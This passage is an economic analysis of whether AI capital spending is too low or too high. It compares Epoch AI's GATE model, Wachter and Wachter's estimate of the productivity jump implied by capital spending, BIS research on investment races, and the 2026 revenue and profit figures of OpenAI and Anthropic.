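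Uncertainty about automation had a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assume a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it would eventually automate all of them. Together with the wedge, this reduced initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still around $16 trillion, or about 40 times the five companies' capex in 2025. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* gives a figure of over a fifth of output under uncertainty, so the size of the reduction evidently depends on the model's settings.

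Even the pessimistic half of those beliefs is optimistic by most economists' standards. In the worked example, automating 30% of tasks raised output by 80%, which would justify a great deal of investment even if automation then stopped. The planner also remains certain about how much compute each level of automation requires. Real investors don't know whether full automation will take 10^33 operations or 10^41, or whether the next tenfold increase in compute will automate anything. This uncertainty gives them good reason to spend in stages and wait for results, while the planner in these runs has much less reason to do so.

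The remaining addition prevents workers from changing tasks, so people whose task is taken over by AI can't help with the others. In the worked example, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks would then raise output by 43% instead of 80%. Reaching the 80% gain would require AI to automate 44% of tasks, which takes about nine times as much training compute on the default settings. Such labour frictions delay the boom more than they limit its eventual size, which fits the statement in *GATE* that they usually have modest effects on the path of growth.

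With all three additions, the simulated world economy grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew in their best years. Growth still exceeds 30% a year around full automation.

### Is the world investing too little, or is the model wrong?

Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, and they argue that current spending is more likely too cautious than a bubble. Several things could hold investors back even if the model were right about the benefits. Companies may expect competitors to share the profits, or governments to tax or restrict AI. Investors may also dislike risks they can't quantify, assume the future will resemble the past, or follow one another.

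Economic theory gives some support to the idea that markets will underinvest. With perfect competition, complete markets and no side effects on others, profit-seeking companies would make the same choices as the planner. Research doesn't meet these conditions, because some of its benefits go to people other than the company that pays for it. Competition can also lead to overinvestment, since companies racing for a dominant position may spend more than the technology is worth to society or duplicate each other's work. Fradkin guesses that uncaptured benefits matter more than racing, though neither economist offers a measurement.

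A larger difficulty is that AI might also do harm, and Potlogea and Ho accept that any case for more investment has to be weighed against that harm. The model leaves out accidents, misuse and political instability, so its planner never slows investment to reduce those risks. If they are serious, the best level of investment could be below the planner's choice even if every equation about output were correct.

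Potlogea and Ho also allow that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Several omissions would make its planner too eager to invest:

- AI in the model needs no bodies. Once a training run is large enough, AI can do physical work without robots, and Benzell points out that full automation would really require replacing much of the world's existing machinery.
- Every pair of tasks has the same elasticity of substitution. Benzell doubts that anyone could estimate a single figure covering both trimming hedges and driving buses, and expects a minority of tasks with no good substitutes to hold back growth.
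- Compute and better algorithms are enough to automate any task. The model has no shortage of training data, and it ignores evidence cited in *GATE* that delays in moving data between chips could limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Even with the best software the model allows, full automation takes about 10^30.
- New systems go to work immediately. Firms do not have to reorganise, retrain their staff or obtain permission from regulators.

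Benzell's main objection is that a single planner, acting for the whole world, decides how much people save. Actual saving depends on governments, people's ages and who receives the income. In the model, who receives the income could change radically, because full automation shifts income from workers to the owners of capital. Benzell had advised Epoch AI to let users set the saving rate, which would separate the question of how much the world will invest in AI from the question of what a given amount of investment will achieve.

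Other omissions make the model too conservative. AI in *GATE* does not speed up research outside computing or make existing machinery more efficient, though it could plausibly do both. Fradkin gives the example of software that decides when to heat and cool a factory. Some AI researchers also expect AI software to improve rapidly without comparable growth in the economy, which the model rules out. Including these possibilities would generally raise the return on AI and widen the gap between the planner's investment and actual investment. Potlogea and Ho cite criticism from both directions as a reason for moderate confidence, but the two sets of errors need not cancel out.

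Errors in the model probably explain more of the gap than underinvestment does. Underinvestment on this scale would leave enormous profits unclaimed, and capturing even a small fraction of them would justify a company spending far more than any did in 2025. The model's dollar figure also assumes adjustment costs that actual chip purchases contradict, and a certainty about automation that no investor has. The world may still be investing too little, but the 60-fold gap is poor evidence of the size of the shortfall.

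Fradkin sees the model's main value in helping technologists and economists understand each other, because its equations make each group's beliefs explicit. Epoch AI lists calibrating the model with real-world data as future work. The forecast of 23% growth in 2027 can't yet serve as a separate test, because it depends on investment that never took place. Checking the equations that turn compute into automation and output requires replacing the planner's choices with companies' actual investment.

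## What growth does observed investment imply?

Jessica Wachter of the Wharton School and Jonathan Wachter of the investment firm Point72 find that productivity in the AI sector must rise about 2.7-fold for the companies' actual and forecast capex to pay off. They estimate that this would add about 5% to US GDP by 2030, even without further breakthroughs. They assume that current investment is about right, whereas *GATE* makes it look far too low.

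### How spending reveals expected productivity

The model divides the economy into an AI sector, represented by the five big technology companies, and everything else. Each sector follows the production function

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3),

where K is capital and z is productivity. Labour has no separate term, so z covers both the number of workers and their efficiency. TFP corresponds to z^(2/3), which means that a 2.7-fold rise in z is a 1.9-fold rise in TFP.

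Each year there is some chance that the AI sector has a boom, which raises its z by a fixed factor. The other sector never has booms. A boom makes existing capital more productive, so companies want more capital than they have and invest to close the gap.

How much capital they want depends on its user cost, the yearly return an asset must earn to cover its financing and its loss of value. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require 15% a year on AI capital after inflation and that it loses 25% of its value each year. A dollar of AI capital must therefore earn 40 cents a year, compared with 12 cents for other capital. Companies keep investing until the last dollar earns exactly that:

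(1/3) × (z/K)^(2/3) = 0.15 + 0.25

The left side is the extra output from one more dollar of capital. If z rises 2.69-fold while K stays the same, that extra output rises from 40 cents to 77 cents. New data centres are then very profitable, and companies keep building until K has also risen 2.69-fold and the return is back at 40 cents. The capital that companies want rises in proportion to z, so we can infer the size of the jump in z from the growth of the capital stock.

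The required return cancels out of this comparison if it is the same before and after the boom. If investors had lowered it from 15% to 10%, companies would have wanted 22% more capital even without any improvement in AI. Wachter and Wachter think required returns have, if anything, risen.

### The size of the jump

The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If this only replaced worn-out capital, and capital depreciates by 25% a year, they had 155/0.25 = $620 billion of capital before the boom. Their spending over 2024–2027, including forecasts, totals $2,452 billion.

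Suppose that productivity jumped by a factor J just before 2024 and that companies adjusted at once. Their four years of spending then had to replace a quarter of the old stock, expand the stock from $620 billion to J times that amount, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (J − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × J)

Solving for J gives

J = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69.

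Using the companies' October guidance for 2026 and calendar-year figures for 2025 raises J only to 2.75. The depreciation rate and the amount of AI spending in 2022 affect J more.

A depreciation rate of 25% corresponds to a four-year life. Most of the companies assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years, although Amazon shortened the life of some equipment from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. Wachter and Wachter also use a rate of 15%, which assumes that a third of the capital is buildings and power supply that last 20 years and the rest is equipment that lasts five. Some estimates put the life of heavily used AI chips at only two to three years, which implies a rate of about 40%.

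If only half of the 2022 spending was for AI, the starting stock was half as large, and the same later spending implies a larger percentage increase. The last column below assumes that the non-AI half stayed at $77.5 billion a year and subtracts it from later spending.

| Depreciation rate | Jump if all 2022 spending was for AI | Jump if half was for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 4.4 |
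| 40% | 3.1 | 5.3 |

Without that subtraction, the middle figure in the last column would be 4.9. Wachter and Wachter's *AI transition calculator* provides a spreadsheet where readers can try other values.

### From the jump to GDP

The AI sector produces 3.1% of output before the boom. Once its capital has adjusted, it produces 2.74 times as much as before, which adds 1.74 × 3.1% = 5.4% to GDP. (The factor is slightly above 2.69 because companies hold some extra capital in case of another boom.) Wachter and Wachter call this the moderate scenario. In the other scenarios, one or two more booms of the same size occur in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% probability.

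| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI share of output | Added GDP | Later AI investment per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | $3,192 billion |

The paper's abstract gives a GDP gain of 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030, but its introduction puts the top figure at about 40. Timing probably explains the difference. In the gradual version of the model, companies close only a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year, and the last boom does not arrive until 2030. GDP would then be about 40% higher in 2030 and reach the 58% gain some years later, once capital had caught up. The 40% figure is therefore the better one for 2030.

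In the moderate scenario, added GDP ranges from 4.8% to 5.9% across all six combinations of depreciation rate and AI share, a much narrower range than that of the jumps. With a user cost of 40 cents and a capital share of one-third, each dollar of AI capital corresponds to $1.20 of yearly output. The jump raises desired capital by about $1,050 billion, and therefore output by about $1,260 billion, or about 5% of GDP. This calculation converts investment into output at a fixed rate, on the assumption that the investment will pay for itself, so the 5% is not evidence that it will.

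The conversion rate is uncertain because a business that consists largely of data centres may have a higher capital share than one-third, the standard figure for a whole economy. At two-thirds, each dollar of capital would correspond to 60 cents of output, and the gain would be about half as large. Wachter and Wachter also credit all the output from the companies' worldwide capital to the US economy.

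However, the model leaves out the large effect that better AI can have on the productivity of the firms that buy it. Jessica Wachter agreed in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026) that this omission makes the GDP estimate too low.

Nearly half of the 5.4% in Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario comes from added capital. The productivity part is about 2.9 points, roughly four times Acemoglu's task-based estimate of 0.7 percentage points over ten years, and it comes over a shorter period. Wachter and Wachter describe even this scenario as an order of magnitude above task-based estimates such as Acemoglu's, but that compares their full 5.4% with a figure for TFP alone.

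### The 50% probabilities

Wachter and Wachter assumed a 50% chance of further booms rather than estimating it, because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at that value. They also point to widely differing forecasts of when AI will match human abilities. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that a coin flip is the best way to model the fact that nobody knows.

A 50% chance of a productivity jump in each of two years is still a strong claim. It implies a 75% chance that productivity in the AI sector will rise at least another 2.7-fold by 2030. The average gain across the three scenarios is 26% of GDP, and about four-fifths of it comes from these possible jumps. The average falls to 16% if the yearly probability is 30%, as the interviewer Teddy Downey suggested, and below 7% if it is 4%, the rate Wachter and Wachter use after 2030.

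The two-year limit is also a modeling choice, though the model needs some limit. At a required return of 15%, a boom probability that stayed above about 9% a year forever would make the AI companies infinitely valuable.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, treats the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and the other two as tail cases. This is a sensible reading of the evidence, but it differs from the paper's probabilities, which make the moderate scenario the less likely outcome.

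### Why does investment keep accelerating?

If a single jump before 2024 explained the spending, companies would have invested most at the start. The table compares the model's path with actual and forecast capex, in billions of dollars. The last column applies the formula for J to the spending from 2024 up to each year.

| Year | Model | Actual or forecast | Jump implied so far |
|---|---|---|---|
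| 2024 | 1,203 | 226 | 1.1 |
| 2025 | 417 | 381 | 1.4 |
| 2026 | 417 | 755 | 2.0 |
| 2027 | 417 | 1,090 | 2.7 |

The estimate in the last column more than doubles as later years are added. If the model had the timing right, it would be the same in every row. Nearly 45% of the spending used to calculate the final figure is an estimate for 2027.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the model can't match the year-to-year path of investment, and use the four-year total to get the order of magnitude. Ordinary adjustment costs would not solve the problem, because they would spread the spending over several years but it would still be highest just after the jump and then decline. For the years from 2029, Wachter and Wachter instead assume that companies close a third of the gap each year. They do not derive this rule from companies' decisions, and it too makes spending decline after a jump. Their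 charts show actual and forecast capex up to 2027 and the model's path from 2028, so the smooth join between the two does not test the model.

The acceleration has at least two plausible explanations, which change the estimate in opposite directions. Shortages of chips and power may have kept companies from expanding as fast as they wanted, in which case the early spending understates the jump. Slides by Wachter and Wachter put J at 3.4 to 5.0 if the catching up comes late in the period. Alternatively, companies may be building in advance for booms they expect later, in which case the jump that has already happened would be smaller than 2.7. Total spending is consistent with either explanation.

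Companies that carry out their plans for 2027 are also betting on more than the moderate scenario, because so much of the spending comes late. Adding up each year's capex and subtracting 25% depreciation gives a capital stock of about $2,160 billion at the end of 2027, 3.5 times the starting stock. The moderate scenario supports only $1,763 billion. In that scenario, AI investment would have to fall from $1,090 billion in 2027 to $441 billion a year. Jessica Wachter expects a massive slowdown if people come to believe that no further booms are on the way.

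### Growth after 2030

Wachter and Wachter infer the long-run chance of a boom from share prices. If dividends grow at a constant rate g and investors require a return r, then

dividend yield = r − g.

The dividend yield of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was 1.06% in May 2026. The paper takes r to be about 8% after inflation, which is the 2.7% yield on inflation-protected government bonds plus a 5% premium for the risk of holding shares, rounded up. Subtracting the dividend yield leaves growth of about 7% a year, all of which the paper attributes to AI booms. Each boom raises productivity by 169%, so a 4% chance of a boom each year produces average growth of 6.8%.

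This calculation leaves out share buybacks. When a company buys back its own shares, it divides its dividends among fewer shares, so dividends per share grow faster than total dividends. The formula gives growth per share, but Wachter and Wachter use the result as the growth of companies' total cash flows. To get total growth, they would have to subtract net buybacks (purchases of shares minus issues of new ones) as a percentage of market value. If net buybacks were 2% a year, growth would be 5% and the boom probability 3%. After 30 years the AI sector would be 4.3 times as productive, compared with 7.2 times in the paper.

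So the omission overstates long-run growth whenever companies buy back more shares than they issue. The correction may be smaller in future, because AI investment is using up the cash that could fund buybacks. Fitzgerald calculates that free cash flow (the money left after capex) at the four largest companies fell by 70% to $62 billion in the year to September 2026.

The risk premium matters just as much. A premium of 3% instead of 5% would lower the growth rate to about 4.6%, and the premium isn't estimated from the AI data. The calculation also relies on the share prices being right. If investors are overoptimistic about AI, the 7% is too high.

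GDP growth approaches 7% only when AI accounts for nearly all output, so 7% is not a forecast for the whole economy over the next few decades. Starting from the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30% to GDP by 2050, or about 1% a year, and 44% of the simulated paths have no boom after 2030. None of this much affects the gains for 2030, which depend mainly on the first jump and the coin flips.

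### What if managers are wrong?

The calculation estimates what managers believe, not actual results, and Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that it assumes in advance that the investment is rational. The paper's slides describe 2.7 as a lower bound on the jump, because companies may expect more than the user cost, and elsewhere as an upper bound on the true gain, because managers may be overoptimistic. Each bound depends on a separate assumption, so if both possibilities are open, 2.7 is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

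In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. If AI turns out to be less useful than managers expect, customers will refuse to pay for more of it, the investments will lose money and some companies may default on their debts. Jessica Wachter replies that the surplus cables eventually came into use, and that share prices are less extreme relative to earnings today than in the dot-com years. The paper also cites American railways, whose owners eventually abandoned about 63% of the track, but only decades after the boom, and GDP per person almost tripled between 1850 and 1910.

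These precedents are less reassuring for AI. Cables and track could sit unused for many years until demand arrived, but a chip that loses a quarter of its value each year has lost two-thirds of it after four years, whether or not anyone uses it. Only the buildings and power supply, about a third of the cost, could sit unused for much longer.

In *Financing the AI boom* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, finds that share prices have risen far beyond what pricing in debt markets would support. Lenders would be more cautious than shareholders in any case, because they gain little from a boom and lose heavily in a bust. But the gap still suggests that the prices behind the 7% growth rate include a good deal of optimism.

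When companies compete for a dominant position, each may invest as if it will win, so together they can invest too much even if none of them is wrong about the technology. A company that expects to double its market share by taking customers from rivals will want twice as much capital, even if AI adds nothing to total output. According to Fortune (2026), the BIS's annual report warned that this competition could leave all the companies exposed to disappointing returns.

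Wachter and Wachter respond by treating each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor. Applying the same formula to each company's own spending gives a jump of 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. (Oracle's figure would be 6.7 if they had not rounded its 2022 capex up from $4.5 billion to $5 billion.) They conclude that the implied jump is high even for individual companies.

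This doesn't answer the objection. The five figures come from dividing up the same total, so their average, weighted by spending in 2022, has to be 2.7. They would be just as high if every company were investing only to take business from the others. The paper does include the caveat that if some of the companies fail, there will be less capital in use and less growth.

The economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul estimates how far AI investment exceeds the efficient level in *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper. In the model, which is calibrated to company accounts and disclosed deals, companies compete for a few dominant positions. Their investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times when demand responds less to price.

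Combining the two models gives a rough estimate of how much a race could matter. If a third of the spending over 2024–2027 was excess, the rest implies a jump of 1.9 and a GDP gain of about 3%. About 1.7 points of that gain would come from productivity, still well above Acemoglu's estimate. If two-thirds was excess, the jump is only 1.2 and the GDP gain about 0.6%, with only about 0.4 points from productivity. The gap between the growth implied by spending and the task-based estimates therefore depends on how much of the spending is due to a race.

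By contrast, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) suggests that companies competing to develop new AI models invest too little, because the business a new model takes from rivals is worth only three-quarters of the benefit that its users receive without paying. Both results could be true, since this one concerns AI models and Rungcharoenkitkul's concerns the whole AI build-out. Wachter and Wachter also point out that companies with monopoly power would restrict investment to keep prices high, so a given amount of spending would imply a larger jump. Cautious managers would have the same effect. Managers who expect a government bailout would take bigger risks, but Wachter and Wachter's model leaves this out.

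We can't tell from spending data how much each of these motives contributes, but we can calculate from the user cost what success would require. At 40 cents per dollar, the $2,160 billion of capital that the five companies will have by the end of 2027 must earn about $865 billion a year after wages, power and other running costs, compared with about $250 billion for their capital in 2022. Jessica Wachter sets 2030 as the deadline for the 2.7-fold rise in productivity, and expects that the companies' earnings would have to rise by roughly the same factor.

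## Do AI developers' revenues fit the models?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI developers, together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly five times as much as a year earlier. If no other AI product contributed revenue, their sales would still have to grow about sixfold to support the capital stock in Wachter and Wachter's model. *GATE* can match today's revenue with either a large or a tiny share of tasks automated, but the growth in revenue fits the tiny share better.

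### Revenue since 2023

OpenAI reported annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of about $2 billion for the end of 2023, and Anthropic reported about $100 million. Dina reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026) that Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, 12 times the 2024 figure. The table shows quarterly revenue since then in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
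|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Q4 2025 | – | 2.0 |
| Q1 2026 | – | 4.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 10.0 | 17.0 |

The Anthropic figures come from its stock-market filings, which Nolan (2026) summarises in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are totals for longer periods minus the other quarters in those periods. OpenAI does not publish accounts, so its figures come from people who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

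Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% on the same usage, so most of the slowdown came from slower growth in usage. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year.

OpenAI's growth sped up to nearly 50% in the third quarter, then apparently stopped. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's hopes, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI calculates this figure by adding income from current subscriptions to a projection of usage over a year. A steady $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter, which should still be more than third-quarter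 revenue, because sales were rising during that quarter. But if sales stay flat, quarterly revenue will stop growing in early 2027.

Most of OpenAI's revenue growth in the third quarter came from businesses. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that business revenue doubled during the quarter and now makes up more than half of the total, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). If business revenue was about $5 billion, its growth accounted for three-quarters of the total increase, and consumer revenue grew by only about 20%. Business sales are more relevant to models of automation because companies buy AI mainly to do paid work.

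### Counting each sale once

In September, news outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, but under its own accounting the correct figure was $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) traces the difference to sales through cloud companies. Under gross accounting, if a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net accounting for some of its partner sales, recording only its own share. It had given investors the $70 billion figure so that they could compare it with Anthropic's.

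Both methods are legitimate. Net revenue is what a developer has available to cover its costs, while gross revenue is what customers pay for AI, which is closer to what growth models describe. If OpenAI's gross revenue was 1.4 times its net revenue throughout the third quarter, customers paid about $14 billion for its AI and $17 billion for Anthropic's, a total of $31 billion, or $124 billion a year.

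Cloud companies also sell AI, but adding their AI revenue to this total would count some sales two or three times. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through Amazon, Amazon keeps $20, and Anthropic spends $58 on computing power rented from Amazon. The three amounts add up to $178, although the customer paid only $100. The overlap is large because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). It is also hard to subtract because Google and Amazon report their biggest sales of computing power to Anthropic only as part of larger totals (capefearadvisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

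Cloud companies add to the industry's revenue by selling their own AI products, such as Google's Gemini, and by renting computing power to other firms for running AI. If these sales were as large as OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, customers would be paying about $250 billion a year for AI. The calculations below use $124 billion, which excludes these sales and is therefore low for the whole industry.

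### What revenue implies about the automated share

*GATE* treats 10% of tasks as already automated. People would earn about $5 trillion a year for doing those tasks, out of $50 trillion in labour pay worldwide. AI revenue of $124 billion is only a fortieth of that $5 trillion, and 0.25% of world labour pay. Even $250 billion would be 0.5%.

This doesn't refute the 10% assumption, because automated work can be very cheap. If AI charged a fortieth of what people charge, $124 billion would buy a tenth of the world's work. *GATE*'s equations allow for even lower prices, because AI may do far more of a task than people ever did. They imply that AI's share of labour income is

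f × k^ρ / (f × k^ρ + 1 − f),

where f is the automated share and k is the amount of work AI does on each automated task, relative to what people do on each of the others. The substitution parameter ρ is again −0.65. Each row of the table gives AI the same 0.25% of labour income.

| Automated share | AI work per task, relative to human work | Price of AI work, relative to human pay | Gain in output from automation |
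|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 340 times | 1/15,000 | 19% |
| 1% | 8.5 times | 1/34 | 1.4% |
| 0.25% | the same | the same | 0.2% |

Revenue growth can help distinguish between these rows, though the level of revenue alone can't. Tasks in *GATE* are poor substitutes for one another, so when AI does more of the tasks it already performs, their price falls faster than their quantity rises, and total revenue falls. Revenue can therefore grow fivefold in a year only if AI takes over new tasks or its work becomes scarcer.

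If k had stayed at 340, a fivefold rise in revenue would require the automated share to rise from about 2.5% to 10% within a year. That would raise world output by about 14%, far more than it actually rose. If AI work were priced like human work, the same growth in revenue would raise output by only about 0.1%. The growth of AI revenue therefore suggests that AI has recently taken over a small share of tasks and that its customers have saved modest amounts. Epoch AI based its range on world spending on computing, so its starting value of 10% could still be right if most of that share is work that ordinary software took over long ago.

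Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan. Sales this concentrated could grow quickly without AI spreading to many kinds of work, which is another reason for caution.

### More output at lower prices

Revenue is price times quantity, and AI prices have fallen so quickly that revenue hides most of the growth in quantity. The economist Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada estimate both for the United States in *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026). They use data centres' electricity consumption to work out how many hours each type of AI chip ran, then value those hours at rental prices. They estimate that US spending on AI computing was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

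These figures assign a rent even to chips that companies own and use themselves, and they include the computing power behind free chatbots, so they don't measure sales. Korinek and McKelvey assume that half the computing power goes to training and research and half to serving users, because there is little evidence on the split. To estimate AI services revenue, they add a 50% markup to the value of the half that serves users, which gives $164 billion for 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of only about $21 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025. Much of the difference is probably AI that companies use in their own products or give away.

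To measure the quantity of AI output, Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest model available at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token (roughly a fragment of a word) fell by about 97% a year. Models also gave longer answers, so the price of a comparable answer fell by less, about 94% a year, or 16-fold. Spending on serving users grew 2.4-fold a year. Since each dollar bought 16 times as much, output grew about 39-fold a year.

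Training output grew almost ninefold a year because companies used more computing power and more efficient algorithms. Combining the two gives growth in AI output of 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real US GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if these improvements had passed fully into final output. They treat this as an upper bound, since better benchmark scores may not be worth proportionally more to users. The blog Conversable Economist gives the example of a user who already finds AI fast and powerful enough, so further improvements add little value.

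The price and quantity figures also give a rough elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which customers increase their use when the price falls by 1%:

ln(39) / ln(16) = 1.3

If this figure were reliable, another 16-fold fall in price would raise spending about 2.4-fold again. With an elasticity of 0.6, close to *GATE*'s elasticity between tasks, the same fall in price would cut spending to about a third. Forecasts of AI revenue therefore depend heavily on the elasticity used.

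However, the calculation assumes that only the price changed. AI also became able to do work that it could not do before, and many companies learned how to use it. Both would have raised demand even if prices had stayed the same. The table shows how much this matters.

| Yearly growth in demand at constant prices | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 |
| 2.4-fold | 1.0 |
| 5-fold | 0.7 |
| 7-fold | 0.6 |

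Anthropic's accounts suggest that demand did shift. A 94% yearly decline halves the price of a given capability every three months, but Anthropic's price reductions between the second and third quarters cost it only about 3% of its revenue. Most of its customers evidently move to better models and use them more, rather than keep buying last year's capability at this year's price.

The estimate is also circular, because Korinek and McKelvey calculate quantity by dividing spending by their price index. The elasticity therefore has to be above 1 whenever spending rises and the index falls. If benchmarks overstate how useful models have become and the true price fell only fourfold a year, the same spending would imply an elasticity of 1.6. Plausible changes in the assumptions can move the estimate from 0.6 to 1.6, so it is not a sound basis for forecasting revenue.

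### How much revenue would justify the investment?

Wachter and Wachter's model doesn't include AI developers' revenue, but it implies how much income the five big technology companies need. The 2.69-fold jump implies a capital stock of about $1.67 trillion, which the companies will reach during 2027 on current plans. At the user cost of 40 cents per dollar (a 15% return plus 25% depreciation), this capital must earn $667 billion a year after running costs. The total hardly depends on the depreciation rate, because faster depreciation raises the yearly cost of each dollar of capital but lowers the estimated stock. Repeating the calculation with 15% depreciation gives $689 billion, and with 40% depreciation it gives $671 billion.

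If the companies' older businesses, such as advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud computing, keep earning the $248 billion that the pre-boom capital required, the boom has to produce the other $419 billion.

For data-centre owners to earn $419 billion a year, AI developers' sales must be larger than that, because only part of each dollar of sales reaches the owners. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the third quarter, based on the research firm Sacra's estimate of a $9.86 billion computing bill. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that electricity and data-centre staff take about 6% of the value of computing, which leaves the owners about 55 cents. At that rate, they would earn $419 billion only if AI sales reached about $760 billion a year, about six times the current $124 billion.

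Wachter and Wachter's own assumption that capital receives a third of output raises the requirement to about $1,260 billion, or ten times current sales. But developers' sales need not provide all of it. Meta, for example, can earn a return on its chips by selling more advertising. If uses like this provided half of the income, developers' sales would have to rise only threefold on the lower estimate.

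Sales would have to grow by about 57% a year to reach $760 billion by the third quarter of 2030, the year of Jessica Wachter's deadline, and by about 79% a year to reach $1,260 billion. Both rates are far below the roughly fivefold growth of the past year. But the model assumes that capital earns its user cost every year, including the years before 2030. By the end of 2026, the five companies will have about $1,430 billion of capital, which needs to earn about $325 billion more than the pre-boom stock did. At 55 cents per dollar, current AI sales provide about $70 billion. Unless the companies' own uses of AI make up most of the difference, much of their new capital is losing money for now, and later earnings will have to be higher to compensate.

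Acemoglu's much smaller estimate of AI's benefits is compatible with a large rise in revenue, because customers' net savings from AI can be much smaller than their spending on it. A TFP gain of 0.7% is worth about $220 billion a year in the United States. If American customers spent $760 billion on AI and gained 29 cents per dollar after paying for it, their total gain would be about that size. Sales on this scale would contradict Acemoglu's estimate only if customers gained considerably more than 29 cents per dollar.

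### Can AI developers become profitable?

In *Russell's Teapot*, the economist Servaas Storm (2026) argues that the AI boom is a bubble in its final stage, with a price war under way and developers unable to recover their rising costs. Storm also expects the productivity gains to be too small and short-lived to justify the capital spending, because workers have to supervise AI tools and correct their errors. In April 2026, Storm described AI firms as "light-years away" from making a profit on their language models.

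Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the quarter that began that month. It returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, when its expenses included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, its operating profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19%. Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares, so it is a poor measure of whether customers cover the cost of the service.

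Storm's description fits OpenAI better. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to 金融界. Revenue grew faster than the loss, so the loss per dollar of sales fell from $1.50 to $1.09. Landymore gives the third-quarter loss as $13.5 billion, which matches the adjusted loss plus $2.6 billion of stock-based pay.

Together the two companies had expenses of about $41 billion, and revenue from customers covered about two-thirds. Investors ultimately have to fund the rest. This weakens the case for treating cloud companies' sales to AI developers as proof of demand, since some of the money comes from investors betting on future revenue.

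Storm cites an Epoch AI analysis of developers' profitability to support the claim that these businesses will probably never become profitable. Korinek and McKelvey cite the same analysis as evidence that developers earn a modest margin on running their models. The two readings are compatible, because a developer can make money on every answer it sells and still lose money after paying to train the next model. Whether developers become profitable overall therefore depends on whether their revenue outgrows the cost of training.

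The best evidence against Storm is how fast Anthropic's revenue has grown while its customers covered nearly all of its costs. Demand also appears to have exceeded Anthropic's capacity. The company spent about $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing power, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed this spending for most of the fall in its margin. A company with spare capacity would have had no reason to pay such prices. Anthropic's costs per customer should fall as it replaces short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity.

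OpenAI's recent experience supports Storm's warning about a price war. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the company had cut prices aggressively. Yet neither individuals nor businesses increased their spending as much as it expected in October and November. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who blamed the weak launch of GPT-6.2. If customers moved to Anthropic, total demand may still have grown. Anthropic's fourth-quarter results will help show whether the problem is limited to OpenAI or the whole industry is slowing.

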